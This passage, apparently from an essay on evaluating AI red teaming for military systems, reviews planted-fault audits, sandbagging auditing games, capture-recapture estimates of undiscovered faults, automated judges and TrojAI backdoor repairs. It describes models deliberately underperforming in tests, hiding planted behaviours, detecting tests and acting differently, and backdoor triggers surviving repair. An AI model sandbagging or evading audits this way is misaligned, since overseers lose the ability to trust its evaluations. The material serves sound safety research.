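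The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the audited model, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool had another language model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, and gave the agent all the results. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of those runs it never tried the method. One tool that altered the audited model's internal activity to make it more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the model began reporting faults it didn't have.

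How the researchers planted a behaviour affected the detection rate about as much as the agent's tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent found 51.3 per cent of behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It found 22.2 per cent in the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. A red team's detection rate on planted faults therefore applies to real faults only if the two are similarly hard to find, and nobody knows in advance whether they are.

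Human auditors can do badly too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed in tests, a behaviour called sandbagging. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, that were meant to arouse suspicion. After up to 160 hours of work, the auditors had identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models.

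The auditors then had another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored both sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, and the auditors' final judgments were correct for two of the five models. Despite the low score, the training result is encouraging for an armed force, which may be able to remove hidden underperformance without knowing which models have it. Five models and one team of auditors are far too few to estimate a general detection rate.

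Recent language models can also detect a test and behave differently during it, as Taylor and colleagues note, so even a well-run test may give a misleading result.

### Estimating what two teams missed

Evaluators can also estimate the number of undiscovered faults without planting any, by having two red teams independently examine the same version of a system and checking how much their findings overlap. Biologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

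Suppose the first team finds 40 faults in the drone's detector, the second finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 per cent. If it found 30 per cent of all faults as well, its own 30 findings imply a total of

N = 40 × 30/12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different faults, which leaves about 42 of an estimated 100 undiscovered. The estimate is rough because it depends on the small number of faults that both teams found. A standard correction for small counts lowers the estimated total to 97, with a margin of error from about 65 to 130.

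*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version of this estimate for ordinary software, in which one team reviews the code and a second team looks for the same flaws before anyone fixes them. The estimate is less useful if developers change the code quickly, since each change may add new flaws. Retraining a detector every month creates the same problem.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. *STAR* (2024), a study of how to organise red teaming, notes that red teamers tend to look for familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, especially if they are rewarded for finding obvious ones. Both teams then find the same easy faults, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total.

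In the extreme case, the detector has another 100 faults that neither team knows how to look for. These faults would not change the teams' lists, so the estimate would still be 100 when the true number was 200. The TrojAI results suggest that shared blind spots are common. Across the first nine rounds, the average correlation between two detectors' outputs ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, although this includes pairs built by the same team.

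The estimate will instead be too high if one team concentrates on cameras and the other on training data, because they will share few findings. The evaluators must also decide when two findings count as the same fault. If they count all missed tanks under printed tarpaulins as one fault, the overlap might rise to 20 and the estimate fall to 60. If they count each print as a separate fault, the overlap might fall to six, which would raise the estimate to 200. Two teams with similar training and tools should treat the estimate as a minimum. Even this minimum may show that many faults remain, so the estimate is most useful as a warning.

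### People and automated red teams

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team explains that the number and variety of products made fully manual testing impractical. The team now uses a software framework called PyRIT to work faster and cover more risks, but still relies on people for judgement and creativity.

Automation also makes the red team easier to evaluate. Sheshadri and colleagues could run their agent 16 times on the same model, while a human team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. They cite an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. Their agent succeeded less often, but the games differed in the model, the tools and the time allowed, so the comparison doesn't show that people are better auditors.

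The most direct comparison of human and automated attackers so far comes from the 2025 attacks on twelve language-model defences. People collectively beat every selected scenario, while the automated attack beat 69 per cent. But the human side had far more people than any military red team could employ, and automated attackers have improved since then. A fairer test would give both sides the same budget and count the distinct faults that experts confirm.

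*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes several measures that would help evaluate a red-teaming system, including how many confirmed faults it finds per hour, how serious and new those faults are, and how often an attack works when repeated. A program that produces 10,000 variations of one known trick would score well on volume but poorly on novelty.

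Evaluators should also ask which faults people and programs each find that the other misses. If people find 40 faults and a program finds 30, with 12 in common, the program found 18 that the people missed. It may be worth running even if most of its findings are less serious.

### Errors by automated judges

When a program makes thousands of attacks, another program, often a language model, has to judge which ones succeeded. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks on the headquarters' summariser succeed. The judge correctly labels 90 per cent of the successes, or 18, but it also labels 5 per cent of the 980 failures, or 49, as successes. It therefore reports 67 successes, more than three times the true number.

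The developers then repair the model, and only ten attacks in 1,000 work, but the judge counts about 59 as successful. The repair has halved the real success rate, while the measured rate has fallen by only an eighth. The judge's errors can also change between versions of the model. If the repaired model explains at length why it is ignoring a planted instruction, an unreliable judge may misclassify the explanation as obedience.

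Experts can correct much of this by checking the 67 reported successes, plus a random sample of the reported failures to estimate how many successes the judge missed. Some outcomes need no judgement. Ordinary software can check whether an agent sent a file to an outside address, and the organisers of a trial on a test range know the tank's true location. Judging whether a summary plays down a troop movement is much harder.

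*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when an attack success rate is a valid measure of a system's safety. Even with a perfect judge, two teams' rates aren't comparable if one team counts any harmful output as a success and the other counts only a completed theft.

A related problem in planted-fault studies is that the scoring can miss real faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to decide whether any of the agent's guesses matched the planted behaviour. The original model also had its own quirks, which the researchers had not removed, so an agent that reported one would have received no credit for finding a real fault.

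### A comparison that would show hardening

None of these measures shows whether red teaming makes a system harder to attack. To test that, the developers could take two copies of the drone detector's version 7 and repair one using a red team's findings. They would work on the other, the control, with the same working hours, computing power and number of new images, but without those findings. A second red team would then attack both copies with equal time and access, preferably without knowing which is which. The following results are invented.

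| Tanks missed | Version 7 | Repaired after red teaming | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the original print, in images held back from the developers | 70% | 22% | 64% |
| Under new prints designed against that version | Not applicable | 45% | 60% |
| Without any cover | 8% | 9% | 7% |

The attackers' success rate fell from 70 to 45 per cent, but attackers who adapted to the control succeeded 60 per cent of the time, so ordinary retraining accounts for ten of those 25 points and red teaming for 15. Without the control, the developers might credit red teaming with the whole fall. Each copy would need several training runs and enough flights to rule out luck.

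Most of the experiment's cost comes from the flights and the second red team. Copies of the model cost almost nothing, which gives AI testers an advantage over anyone running a controlled trial on ships or infantry.

TrojAI's repair rounds meet part of this standard. Evaluators measured the same models before and after each repair, using triggered inputs that they had held back. They scored the repair as

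fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × Q₁/Q₀

where A is the trigger's success rate, Q the model's ordinary performance, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 96 to 24 per cent and accuracy from 80 to 76 per cent, its fidelity is 0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 0.71.

One method scored above 0.9 on image classifiers, but the best entry on language models scored 0.52, and its repaired models still responded to their triggers about 66 per cent of the time. The score is higher than that response rate suggests because it also averages in clean models, which are scored only on their performance. An entry called "trojai-example", apparently the organisers' own sample, scored 0.45, so the best team improved only a little on a simple method. No attacker then redesigned the backdoors to survive the repairs, and Reese and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks easily break defences that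 rely on rules of thumb.

The KataGo experiments come closer, since a new attacker adapted to the hardened program. However, they mainly compared that program with the original, not with a copy trained for just as long without attacks. The studies that broke published defences for image and language models also used adaptive attackers, but they tested finished defences and did not measure what a red team's findings had contributed. SABER will measure attacks in much more realistic conditions than any of these studies, but it does not include repairing the weaknesses found.

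### The charge that red teaming is too narrow

Even a perfect result in such an experiment would apply only to the detector, so it would not address the complaint by Majumdar and his co-authors that AI red teams neglect the plan around the model. An earlier critique, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), lists questions organisers should answer first, including what they are testing, which threat they are considering and what would count as success. It also cites a warning that red teaming "is not an audit". People who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they know of.

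*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) acknowledges that AI red teaming lacks a coherent theory and is not a complete solution. It recommends making red teaming one part of a wider testing programme and involving the public and independent evaluators, who may notice harms that developers overlook. An army can't open a classified detector to the public, but it could invite a second team from another service or an allied country. This would also make the estimate of undiscovered faults more credible.

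Narrow tests are also easier to score. Testers can count the tanks a model misses and repeat the count on the next version, whereas a red team's doubts about a commander's plan are hard to score. The critics are right that such counts leave out broader questions, but testers can measure some of those too by planting faults in the work of a whole headquarters. Suppose organisers slip 20 forged reports into a two-week staff exercise. If the summariser passes on 12 and the officers catch nine of those, three forgeries reach the commander. Repeating the exercise with new forgeries after changing the model or the officers' training would show whether that number falls.
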